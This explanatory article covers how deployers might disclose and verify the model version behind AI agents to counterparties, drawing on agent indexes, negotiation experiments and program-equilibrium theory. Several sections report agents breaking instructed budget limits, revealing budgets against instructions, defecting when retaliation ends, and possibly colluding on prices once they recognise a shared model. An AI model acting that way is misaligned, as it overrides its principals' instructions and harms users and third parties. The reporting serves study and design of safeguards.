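# Disclosing and attesting the model version behind an AI agent to its counterparties

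## What a counterparty can see of an AI agent today

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses the next step of a task and carries it out through software tools, such as by searching, sending messages, filling in forms or placing orders. Businesses now use agents to buy, sell and negotiate, so agents deal with people and companies that never chose them and have no contract with their makers. An agent's counterparty is any person, business, online service or other agent that deals with it without being its user. Model disclosure means telling counterparties which model an agent runs on. Methods range from a line of text in a public file to evidence that a processor signs with a key built into the chip.

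Suppose an industrial valve maker's sales agent has dealt with one customer's purchasing agent for eight months. The valve maker's staff have learned that the purchasing agent opens about 10% under list price, settles in two rounds and confirms the delivery address before every order. Then, overnight, the software firm that runs the purchasing agent replaces its model with a newer one. The next morning's message comes from the same address, under the same name and with the same credentials, but the agent opens at 25% under list and orders without confirming the delivery address.

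### The layers of an agent and the parties around it

The valve maker can see that something has changed, but not what. The cause could be a new model, a new instruction to bargain harder, or a fault that wiped the agent's notes on past orders. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) separate the trained model, the configured agent, the running process and the authority delegated to it, arguing that confusing them leads to mismatched solutions. For the valve maker's problem, it is more useful to divide the first two slightly further.

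| Layer | What it is | Who usually controls it | What a change might look like from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that training produced | Provider | A new bargaining style, new kinds of mistake |
| Serving settings | Numerical precision, sampling rules and the like | Provider, partly deployer | Small shifts in wording or reliability |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that precede any conversation | Deployer | A lower opening offer, a new spending limit |
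| Harness | The software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act | Deployer, or a provider that rents it out | A skipped address check, different timing |
| Tools | The searches, databases and payment systems within reach | Deployer | Sudden knowledge of rivals' prices |
| Memory | Notes from earlier exchanges | Deployer and user | Agreed terms forgotten |

For disclosure purposes, a model version is one fixed set of weights together with its serving settings. The model version and the agent's other layers can change independently.

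The purchasing agent has a provider, a deployer and a user. The provider is the company that runs the model and sells access to it. The deployer built the agent on that model and put it to work; here that is the software firm, though a provider can be its own deployer. The user is the customer's purchasing manager, and the valve maker is the counterparty. The customer is also a counterparty of the valve maker's sales agent, and knows no more about that agent's model. It may also be unclear which copy of the purchasing agent the valve maker has been talking to. An instance is one running agent with its own user, history and tools, and Otsuka and colleagues point out that the same configuration may run as thousands of instances at once.

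If the deployer doesn't tell any counterparty about the swap, it has made a silent update. The deployer itself may not know about the swap, depending partly on the model name in its code.

### Names that move and names that stay fixed

A deployer selects a model by putting a name in each request to the provider. Some of these names are pointers, which the provider can move to a new model. OpenAI's `chat-latest` points to the latest model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists its release on 28 May 2026 and moves to new versions on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October. A purchasing agent built on that name in May was therefore using its fourth version by mid-October, without the deployer changing any code. OpenAI recommends other names for production use and warns in each entry that `chat-latest` will keep changing. The deployer has therefore been warned, but the valve maker has no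 reason to read the changelog of a company it does not buy from.

Other names stay fixed. OpenAI calls a fixed version a snapshot, and its model page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists only the undated name `gpt-6-astra` under snapshots and aliases. Anthropic used to put a date in its fixed names, as in `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company dropped the date with the 4.6 generation, but `claude-sonnet-4-6` still refers to a single snapshot, and any update ships under a new name. However, `claude-sonnet-4-5`, which has the same form, is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot, so it can later refer to a different one. A counterparty therefore cannot tell from the form of a name whether it is fixed. A disclosure should include the fixed name and a statement that it is fixed.

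A model's behaviour can change even when its name stays the same. Anthropic promises not to change the weights or configuration behind a name, but it does change the machinery around the model, such as the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic, and it warns that this occasionally produces minor differences in behaviour. The differences may not be minor for every customer. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug that had degraded how both models understood images. It kept the names and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. For a purchasing agent that reads scanned quotations, that fix could easily matter more than a move to the next snapshot. Providers also change the harness. OpenAI offers one through its Agents API, and on 30 October it changed how that harness condenses long conversations by default.

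### Hashes and signatures

Unlike a name, which depends on the provider's bookkeeping, a hash depends on the file itself. It is a short fingerprint that a public formula computes from a file of any size. SHA-256, a very common formula, always produces 64 hexadecimal characters. Changing a single number in the weights changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same one.

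The valve maker cannot recompute the hash of weights that the provider keeps secret, but it can compare today's hash with last month's. If they differ, the declared file has changed. The valve maker cannot tell from the hashes how much has changed, because correcting a comma in a system prompt alters the hash as thoroughly as rewriting the negotiating brief. Hashing also doesn't fully protect a short system prompt, since anyone who can guess its full text can hash the guess and see whether it matches.

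A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular private key issued a message and that nobody altered it afterwards. The signer's software computes a code from the message and the private key, and anyone with the matching public key, which the signer publishes, can check that the code fits the message. The signature does not show that the message is true. A deployer could sign the declaration "this agent runs `claude-sonnet-4-6`" while its servers run a cheaper model, and the signature would pass every check. The valve maker gains a statement that the deployer cannot easily disown later, which may help a good deal in a contract dispute but very little during the negotiation.

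### The 2025 AI Agent Index

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic record of what is publicly known about deployed agents. It covers 30 agents, chosen from 95 candidates because they could act with some independence, were open to the public, served general purposes and had either a large audience or a prominent developer. Twelve are chat products with tools, five are browser agents and thirteen are enterprise platforms on which businesses build their own agents. The purchasing agent in the example would most likely be built on one of those thirteen. The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, 1,350 in all, using public information up to 31 December 2025, and a second annotator reviewed every entry. The companies had four weeks to send corrections but gave substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

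The Index records what agents' makers have documented, and its researchers ran no experiments. An entry of "None found" means the maker has published nothing about that item, though the agent may still disclose it in practice. There are 227 such entries, most often in the fields on safety and on how the agent interacts with the outside world, which are the fields a counterparty would care about. The counts are about a year old. For instance, the Index lists Anthropic as publishing no fixed network addresses for its web agents, but Anthropic was publishing them by October 2026.

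### Four questions about an agent

A counterparty who asks an agent to identify itself may want to know whether it is an AI, whose it is, what it is allowed to do, or which model it runs on. After a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, a body that sets internet standards, Flanagan (2026) made a similar complaint in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* People who want to identify agents have different problems in mind, and some of those problems do not require identifying the agent. Current practice addresses some of the four questions much better than others.

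The simplest thing a counterparty might want to know is whether the other side is an AI, and even here documentation is thin. For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that they disclose this by default to users or third parties, and the enterprise platforms generally left disclosure to the business deploying the agent. Website owners can often work it out themselves. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) had seven browsing agents perform set tasks on a test website, a thousand trials each, alongside 56 students. The agents differed from the students in habits such as pasting text instead of typing it, or jumping to a button without moving the mouse there. The researchers' classifier detected all seven agents, while the bot detection of Cloudflare, a company that protects many websites, detected one. Technical traces of the browser were less useful because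 several agents shared the same ones. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) added traces from the network connection and the request headers, which made it possible to tell six web agents from people and from one another. Both methods require the agent to visit a website, so they would not help the valve maker, whose sales agent receives plain messages.

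A website has two common clues to whose agent is visiting: the user-agent string (text in which a browser or bot names itself) and the network address the request comes from. In the Index, seven of the 30 agents had stable user-agent strings and published address ranges that a site could check them against. Six used strings resembling Chrome's and connected from home or local addresses, so they looked like human visitors. One, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its web requests.

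Deployers are reluctant to name their agents because websites refuse declared bots more often than browsers. In October 2026, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026, *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*) visited popular websites with software that was identical except for the name it declared. Of the 4,705 sites they could compare, 21% refused a visitor calling itself ChatGPT-User, 5.7% refused an unknown bot and 0.5% refused one calling itself Firefox. They also sent Anthropic's own page fetcher to 180 pages that had refused their imitation of it. The real fetcher used the same name but came from an address on Anthropic's published list, and it received 77% of the pages. So the sites were mostly refusing names they couldn't verify. A small deployer with no published addresses can't offer that proof, so its agent is more likely to be refused if it declares its name honestly. Even a name verified this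 way identifies only the company and the service, not the model version.

Good tools exist for establishing what an agent is authorised to do in simple cases. A purchasing manager can grant the agent an access token, a digital pass that limits what it can do and traces back to whoever granted it. Otsuka and colleagues judge that this works for one step of delegation, but that no deployed standard covers a chain in which one agent passes part of its task to another. Practice lags behind the tools. In a survey they cite, only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as separate identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared keys, so a counterparty could not tell from the key which agent sent an order. An agent's authority is also independent of its software. Flanagan observes that knowing which program makes a request reveals very little about whether it should be allowed to.

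The Index records what each developer publishes about the model behind its product, but not whether outsiders learn the model during a transaction. Nearly all 30 agents relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so the valve maker could guess the family with fair odds but would still not know the version. Knowing the product's name would help little, because nine of the thirteen enterprise platforms let the customer choose among models from several providers. The classifiers that tell agents apart by their traces have the same limit, since they identify the product, such as Comet or Manus.

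The most likely place to look for the model behind an agent is its agent card, a public file in which the agent describes itself to other agents under Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google released in April 2025. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) probed 36.1 million internet domains for these files and found 310 valid ones. The search would have missed cards in private registries, so the true number is higher, but open publication is plainly rare. The card format has 14 fields, eight of them compulsory, but none for the model. The compulsory "version" field holds the publisher's own version number for the agent, which need not change when the model does. A publisher could name the model in the free-text description, but nothing obliges it to keep that entry current.

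Some deployers could not fill in such a field even if it existed. HubSpot's Breeze, one of the platforms Staufer and colleagues examined closely, selects among OpenAI's models automatically, and the business that sets up the agent cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. If the business wanted to tell the valve maker which version placed Monday's order, it would probably have to ask HubSpot.

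## What counterparties gain from knowing the model

The valve maker gains from learning the purchasing agent's model version only if that changes how it handles the order. It could refuse the order, ask for a deposit, use a stronger negotiating agent of its own, or offer terms that it would give only to an agent whose conduct it could predict.

### What a version is worth in a deal

Suppose every purchasing agent in the market runs one of two versions. Version A agents honour 95% of their deals, and version B agents honour 70%. The valve maker earns 10 from a kept deal and loses 30 on a broken one, because it has already cut the metal. On average, a deal with a version A agent is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 30 = 8, and a deal with a version B agent is worth 0.70 × 10 − 0.30 × 30 = −2.

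If 60% of agents run version A and the valve maker can't tell which ones, dealing with everyone earns it 0.6 × 8 − 0.4 × 2 = 4.0 per agent it meets. If it knows the version, it deals only with A and earns 4.8. If only 10% run A, dealing with everyone would lose 1.0 per agent, so a valve maker that can't tell the versions apart refuses them all and earns nothing. It would earn 0.8 if it knew the version. Refusing everyone also loses business for the deployers of version A, even though their agents are reliable, so they have a reason to disclose the version even if nobody asks.

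| Share running A | Best policy when blind | Blind earnings | Earnings when the version is known | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Deal with everyone | 7.5 | 7.6 | 0.1 |
| 60% | Deal with everyone | 4.0 | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| 20% | Either | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 10% | Refuse everyone | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The gain is largest when a valve maker who doesn't know the version is almost indifferent between trading and refusing, and it is close to zero when nearly everyone runs the same version. It would also be zero if B honoured 80% of its deals, because a deal with B would then be worth 2 and the valve maker would trade with both versions anyway. With these payoffs, knowing the version helps only if it lets the valve maker work out whether an agent honours more or less than 75% of its deals.

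The calculation assumes that deployers tell the truth. If every deployer of B declares version A, the valve maker is back to 4.0 in the first market and again refuses everyone in the last. The calculation also assumes that the valve maker knows the 95% and 70% figures, which it could hardly work out from its own orders. Over ten deals, an agent on B would break about three, at a cost of 90, before the pattern was clear. A version name helps because others may already have tested that version.

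### Predicting conduct from tests

Most such tests use simple games. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both do well if both cooperate, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play 38 games, including several versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Scores in coordination games, where the players' interests mostly coincide, varied much less, from 0.62 to 0.85. A counterparty therefore could not guess how cooperative a model is from how competent it is.

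The maker's name isn't a good substitute for the version either. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 8.3% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 28.5% and Gemini 3 Flash 56.8%. Among OpenAI's small models, the rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini, yet the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Anthropic's four larger models were an exception. Their rates were all between 69.0% and 71.5%, so knowing the maker and the size would have been nearly enough to predict them.

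Some of the differences would affect the contract terms a supplier wants. In ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9% of the time in the first round and more than 54% of the time through the ninth. It never cooperated in the tenth, when the other player could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 56.9% of the time in the last round. A supplier that expected an agent to behave like Gemini 3 Pro would worry most about the final order under a contract.

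The 48-fold gap between the extremes probably overstates the difference, partly because the models faced different opponents. Affonso's nine larger models, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only against fixed strategies, with one trial per pairing, while the smaller ones also played each other. A fairer comparison is how often each model cooperated right after its opponent did, which was 92.8% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.1% for GPT-5 Nano. That gap is still very large, but it comes from a game played for points. Affonso notes that nobody has yet tested whether these dispositions carry over to negotiations in ordinary language with real money at stake.

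Some evidence suggests that a model's behavior depends less on its partner than a person's does, which would make knowing the version more informative. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares models with a human dataset in which people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner but 28.5% when partners changed between rounds. Several models tended strongly to cooperate in both conditions.

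A counterparty can also learn how an agent behaves by watching it. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, 2025) entered language models in a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas against 240 classical strategies. When an opponent switched strategy mid-game, the models responded within a few rounds. The valve maker's sales agent might adapt as quickly to a changed purchasing agent, but each of its rounds is an order, and each broken order costs 30. Disclosure is therefore worth most at the start of a relationship and just after a change, when the record of past dealings is short or out of date.

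### Choosing safeguards

A counterparty that knows the model can take more measured precautions than refusing to deal. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives the case of a party that knows it is dealing with an AI but not that this system is unusually easy to attack. If it knew of the weakness, it could review the system's actions before relying on them, or stay away. The paper adds that information about the system would help an investigator when the party seeks redress. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a certification scheme that would warn others away from agents that lack certain safeguards, much as browsers flag websites without encryption.

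*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which buyer agents were given a budget and told to reject anything above it. Agents running Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, broke the limit in 11.8% of cases, those running GPT-3.5 in 6.3% and those running GPT-4o-mini in 0.4%. A seller who knew that a large order came from an agent running Qwen2.5-7B would be wise to ask a person to confirm it, since a customer may well dispute a purchase they didn't authorise. The extra step would rarely be worth the delay for GPT-4o-mini.

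Safeguards also reduce the value of knowing the version. Suppose the valve maker can ask for a deposit, which costs it 2 per deal in paperwork and lost goodwill but cuts the loss on a broken deal from 30 to 5. A deal with B is now worth 3.5. A deal with A is worth 7.25 with the deposit and 8 without, so a valve maker that knows the version asks only B for one. With 60% of agents on A, it earns 6.2. A valve maker that doesn't know the version asks everyone for a deposit and earns 5.75, so the gain from knowing has fallen from 0.8 to 0.45. With 10% on A, the gain falls to less than 0.1, and the deployers of A keep their trade. A designer should therefore check what protection counterparties already have, because naming the model adds little where a deposit, an escrow account or a confirmation call works cheaply for any agent.

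### Unequal bargainers

A weaker model can cost its user money even when it follows every instruction. Zhu and colleagues had nine models bargain over real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. The seller agent was given the wholesale cost, the buyer agent was given a budget, and each pair had up to 30 rounds to agree. The researchers used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and compared 39 negotiations that every pairing had completed. When a weaker model bought from DeepSeek-R1, it paid 1% to 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 paid when buying from itself. When a weaker model sold to DeepSeek-R1, it took in 7% to 14% less. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so a few expensive properties must account for much of these figures.

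The choice of seller model affected the discount much more than the choice of buyer model. Changing the seller moved the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, while changing the buyer moved it by only 2.6 points when GPT-3.5 was the seller. If that holds for newer models, the valve maker would gain more from upgrading its own sales agent than from learning which model its customer uses.

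Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) repeated the comparison with real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and agents then haggled for them in a Slack channel with a budget of $100 each. In two of the four runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. For the same item, an Opus seller obtained $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. Opus sold one broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold the same bike to the same person for $38.

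The participants did not notice the mismatch. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides, and the averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. If people can't detect a mismatch, disclosure may be their only way to learn of it.

However, both experiments measured how much a party loses by having the weaker model, and neither tested whether knowing about the mismatch would help. Anthropic kept the models secret until the end, and Zhu and colleagues did not include disclosure as an experimental condition. The benefit would depend on what the weaker side could do with the information. A customer with a Haiku agent could rent a better model, ask for a fixed price, or collect rival quotes. A customer that could do none of these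 would probably overpay even if it knew about the mismatch.

### Telling an agent who is on the other side

In the examples so far, people use the version to set policy. The agent may also react to the information, and not always sensibly. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) studied this with a 20-round public goods game. In each round, two models received ten points apiece and decided how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and split it evenly. If both models gave everything, each ended the round with 16 points instead of 10. But each point a model gave returned only 0.8 to it, so whatever the other model did, it earned more that round by keeping its points.

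The researchers paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3. They told each model either that it was playing "another AI agent" or, falsely, that it was playing itself. They also varied the system prompt, which told models to put the common good first, told them to put their own payoff first, or gave neither instruction. Each combination ran for 100 games. The opponent's supposed identity changed average contributions by up to four points out of ten, but the direction depended on the prompt. When both players had selfish prompts, GPT-4o gave an average of 3.0 points more when told it was playing itself. When both had cooperative prompts, it gave 2.3 points less.

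Much of the effect disappeared when Long and Teplica reworded the prompts, stopped reminding the models who their opponent was, and no longer asked for reasoning before each move. GPT-4o's extra 3.0 points under selfish prompts shrank to 0.1. For Llama 4 and Qwen3, the effect under selfish prompts changed sign. Long and Teplica stress that statistically significant differences remained. The instability matters more for designing a disclosure, because nobody could predict from these results whether naming the model would make an agent more or less generous.

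In a third experiment, four copies of one model played together, and the researchers truthfully told them so in half the games. With a cooperative prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 gave up to 2.5 points more when told, and Llama 4 gave up to 1.5 more. GPT-4o showed no significant difference. With a selfish prompt, Llama 4 gave less when told. Most disclosures would truthfully tell a model that it faces a different named model, but none of the three experiments tested this.

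Human counterparties seem to cooperate much more after a short conversation. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against GPT-5.2. One exchange of messages before the game raised cooperation from 49% to 84%, and chatting before every round added less than one percentage point. People used different strategies when another person replaced the model. Still, a business that wants more cooperation from its human counterparties might do better to let its agent talk to them than to disclose its model version.

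### Cooperation that depends on the other side's program

Game theorists have a more ambitious use for transparency. In a prisoner's dilemma, two parties who will deal only once have no future dealings to protect, so both defect and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. If each could see how the other would decide, they might cooperate.

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz found a way to sustain cooperation in this kind of game, which *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) restates. Each player submits a program instead of a move, and each program can read the other's source code. If both submit the program "cooperate if the other program is an exact copy of this one; otherwise defect", the programs match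 and both players get 3. If one player then changes its program to defect, the programs no longer match, so the other program defects too and both players get 1. Neither player can gain by changing its program, so the pair is an equilibrium, which Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium.

For this to work, each program must be able to read all the code that decides the other's move, and that code must be what actually runs. A model name is not enough, because two agents on the same version can have opposite instructions in their system prompts, and one may cooperate while the other defects. A trustworthy hash of the entire agent would work better, since an exact-copy test only checks whether two things are identical. But a buyer's agent and a seller's agent have different instructions and memories, so their hashes would never match.

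Later work relaxed the demand for identical code. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) built programs that search for a mathematical proof of what the other program will do. These programs can cooperate with others whose code differs from theirs, and they never cooperate with one that defects. However, nobody knows how to extract such a proof from the weights of a large language model. Oesterheld replaced proof with simulation. His program cooperates automatically with a small probability, and otherwise runs the other program and copies what it does. The small chance of automatic cooperation keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever. Knowing the model's name would help the valve maker a little, because it could rent the same model and test it. But without the purchasing agent's system prompt, tools and memory, the valve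 maker would be simulating a different agent.

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) requires much less. Each agent sees a single number that measures how differently the two agents decide, with random noise added. The agent cooperates if the number is at or below a threshold its owner chose. In the simplest example, the number is the gap between the two owners' thresholds plus noise between 0 and 1. If both owners choose a threshold of 1, the number never exceeds it, so both agents always cooperate and each owner earns 3.

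If one owner tries to cheat a little by lowering its threshold to 0.9, the gap is 0.1, so each agent sees a number between 0.1 and 1.1. The cheat's agent then cooperates 80% of the time and the other agent 90%. In this game, a player receives 3 whenever the other side cooperates, plus 1 whenever the player itself defects, so the cheat earns 3 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.2 = 2.9 on average, less than the 3 it earned before lowering its threshold.

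This mechanism fails if the agents compare only declared model names, because an owner can add a line to the system prompt telling its agent to defect without changing the name. The other agent still sees a match and cooperates, so the defector earns 4. Similarity supports cooperation only if the measure of it changes when an agent's conduct changes. Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that it might be enough for agents to know that similar learning procedures produced them both. A verified model name comes close to giving them that knowledge, but it would be enough only where a deployer could not easily change the agent's conduct by other means.

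Agents can learn this kind of cooperation, at least in a small setting. Researchers trained pairs of neural networks on a more complex prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays −1 and mutual defection −5. Pairs that only learned to respond to each other generally ended in mutual defection. When the researchers first pretrained networks to do well against copies of themselves and against random opponents, 26 of 28 pairs settled on partial cooperation. The average payoff was about −2.8. The networks received a measurement of how much their policies differed, which no agent on the market can get from its counterparty today.

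Disclosure is hardest when showing how an agent decides would also expose a secret. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries bargaining over territory. One could avoid a war by proving that its army is strong, but the inspectors who confirmed this would also discover a weak point that the other country could attack. So it keeps the inspectors out, and the countries go to war. A purchasing agent has the same problem if the instructions it would show to prove it will honour a deal also contain the highest price it may pay.

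In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, each party's program reveals its secret only to a program that will reveal its own in return and carry out the agreed action. They prove that parties with this ability can reach any efficient outcome that leaves each at least as well off as it would be if the others punished it. To use the scheme, a party must be able to read the other's commitment, verify the secret, and confirm that the code it has read governs the other's behaviour, but a model name contains neither a commitment nor a secret.

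The two researchers state that no present AI system can do all this. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) adds that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that copies of the agents could inspect each other inside a secure box, which would delete its contents if a copy tried to carry out anything it should not. Program equilibrium is therefore a poor argument for publishing model names and a better one for finding ways to prove particular facts about how an agent will behave.

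### The same model under another prompt

Chan, Kolt and colleagues want identifiers for individual instances as well as for systems, because instances of one system can behave differently. Users may have given them different instructions, an attacker may have hijacked one, or one may have malfunctioned. Test results for a model version show how it behaves under the testers' prompt, which a deployer has no reason to use.

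How much the prompt matters seems to depend on what it changes. In *Project Deal*, some participants told their agents to bargain hard. Once Anthropic allowed for the higher asking prices they had set, the instruction had no significant effect on what they earned as sellers, and aggressive buyers did not pay less. The choice of model mattered more. Anthropic notes that this is in some tension with research by Imas, Lee and Misra, who found that prompting strategies do affect results. In Long and Teplica's games, the prompt set the models' goal and reversed the effect of naming the opponent. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) gave four models different personalities and ways of sending messages. With GPT-4o, pairs of cooperative personalities kept cooperating fully in all four games, while other pairings generally cooperated less when the game was repeated than when it was played once. The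 kind of message that changed behavior most also varied between models.

In the earlier example, suppose 30% of deployers on version A use a prompt that makes their agents as unreliable as B. A deal with a declared A is then worth 0.7 × 8 − 0.3 × 2 = 5 instead of 8. The label would remain useful until 80% of deployers on A used such a prompt. But deployers who use a careful prompt lose by sharing a label with the others, so they would want to disclose more than the model.

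### Exploitation and collusion

Knowing the model can help a counterparty exploit an agent as well as protect itself. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, sellers sometimes asked buyers for their budget early on. Many buyer agents revealed it despite instructions not to unless necessary, and some then paid more than the list price. DeepSeek's models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 never overpaid like this, but all the other models did to some degree. A seller who knew that a customer's agent ran one of those other models would have reason to ask for the budget. Affonso cites a study of shopping agents by Allouah and colleagues in which one Fitbit accounted for 45% of purchases when the agent ran Claude Sonnet 4 and 6% when it ran GPT-5.1. A shop that could see which model an agent ran could rearrange its product listings to suit that model's preferences, and an attacker could prepare for its known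 weaknesses.

In *From Design to Disclosure* (2024), a buyer that learns exactly what kind of seller it faces can set terms that the seller will only just accept. The paper proves that a party able to disclose verified facts about itself can, in some equilibria, end up worse off than if it had no such ability. The effect of disclosure therefore depends heavily on what the parties are bargaining about. In the example of versions A and B, disclosure creates value because good deals go ahead and bad ones don't. When two agents are only haggling over a price, it mostly moves money from one side to the other.

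Agents that recognise each other might also cooperate at somebody else's expense. The mathematics of similarity-based cooperation also applies to two sellers keeping their prices high. If both run the same model and know it, each has some reason to expect that if it holds its price, the other will too. Affonso points to work by Calvano and colleagues in which simple pricing programs learned to charge collusive prices without being programmed to. Those programs did not need to know each other's identity. Disclosure could help language models reach the same result faster, but neither Affonso nor Long and Teplica tested that, and the unstable effects in *The AI in the Mirror* make the strength of any such effect hard to predict.

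A business can limit this risk by giving the model version to the people or software that approve its orders and keeping it out of its negotiating agent's prompt. The agents may still tell each other which model they are. In *Project Deal*, one agent offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls and mentioned that it was Claude, buying a present for itself. The seller's agent expressed delight that they were going to "a fellow Claude".

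## Deciding what to identify and what to reveal

Before disclosing anything, the purchasing agent's deployer has to decide what the identifier refers to, which facts to attach to it, and who may see each fact. Three papers led by Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, set out most of the options.

### What the identifier names

An identifier can name a model family, a fixed version, a deployed system or an instance. "Claude" is a family, and `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a version, which many deployers use with different prompts. An identifier for the deployed system covers the model plus its prompt, harness and tools. An instance identifier picks out one running copy, which is useful if only that copy has malfunctioned.

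In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) left open whether an agent's identifier should point to a particular agent or show only that some agent was involved. They also asked which of an agent's outputs should carry the identifier and who should be able to see it. A purchase probably should carry one, while other actions might need one only above a certain size. When an agent sends a request to another company's software, the identifier can be a header, a line of text sent with the request. They called all the information attached to an identifier an "agent card", whether it concerned the underlying system, the instance, or the people and companies behind the agent. Agent2Agent's later card holds much less information.

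*IDs for AI Systems* built on this and gave the identifier the form `system_identifier:instance_identifier`. All instances of a system share the first part, and each has its own second part. The system identifier changes if the underlying model changes. Fine-tuning (training a model further on extra data) also produces a new system identifier, with a link back to the original. If a user saves a session and reloads it, the paper tentatively suggests keeping the old identifier, because the session's history still affects how the agent behaves.

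The scheme also links parent agents to the agents they start. In one of the paper's scenarios, a scammer's agent creates several sub-agents, possibly through different companies, to make fraudulent phone calls. An investigator who has the identifier from one call can follow the links back to the original agent and its user. A determined scammer could avoid this, for instance by copying the contents of one session into a new one by hand. Someone who combines two companies' models in their own software would also escape notice, since neither company can see the combination.

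Under this scheme, the overnight change of model would have given the purchasing agent a new system identifier, and the valve maker would have known at once that it was dealing with a different system. However, the rule applies only to changes of model, so a deployer could rewrite the prompt to bargain harder and keep the old identifier. A designer should extend the rule to the prompt, harness and tools.

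An instance is roughly one chat session, and a purchasing agent may well start a new session for each order. Its instance identifier would then change with every order, so the valve maker could not use it to look up eight months of dealings. The agent therefore also needs a name that stays the same across sessions and system changes. With that name and the system identifier, the valve maker can recognize its trading partner and see when the partner's system has changed.

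*Infrastructure for AI Agents* added identity binding and certification to what an identifier can carry. Identity binding means checking who a person or company is and linking them to the agent or its actions. Their name need not be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it in a dispute. Certification means that a user, a deployer or an outside auditor makes a claim about the agent that others can check and the certifier can withdraw. Identity binding may matter more to the valve maker than anything about the model, because the maker needs to know whom to pursue over an unpaid order. A limitation noted in the paper is that agent IDs are useful only if other parties recognise them, so a deployer gains little by inventing its own format.

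### Which facts to attach

*IDs for AI Systems* tentatively suggests attaching a system card (a document describing the system, its tests and its known risks), a database of incidents, and links to parent and child agents to the first version of an ID. A trading partner would also want to know the model version, the tools the agent can use, and something about its system prompt.

Each layer should have its own field. If the model field has changed and the prompt field hasn't, the valve maker can reasonably suspect that the missing address check comes from the new model. A single hash of the whole agent would show only that something had changed. If the hash also covered the agent's memory, it would change after every order, and the valve maker would soon ignore it.

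Many agents have little documentation to attach. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, which summarises the AI Agent Index, developers published a system card for the agent itself for only four of 30 agents. They disclosed no internal safety results for 25 agents and no third-party test data for 23, and published known security incidents or concerns for five. Information about the underlying models is also patchy. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which grades AI developers on openness, Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero on every indicator for information about the model itself.

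If a provider publishes a system card for its model, the deployer can link to it, but the provider ran its tests without the deployer's prompt and tools. The valve maker would probably learn more from a hundred simulated orders run on the agent's current configuration. These would cost the deployer little, though the valve maker would have to trust the deployer's test of its own agent.

An incident record should state its scope and the total number of transactions it covers, since two broken orders out of ten are much worse than two out of a thousand. An incident can belong to one instance, one user, one version or every version of a system, and *IDs for AI Systems* would let a single ID link to records at several of these levels. A record for the model version fills up quickly because it covers many deployers, but it mixes careful deployers with careless ones.

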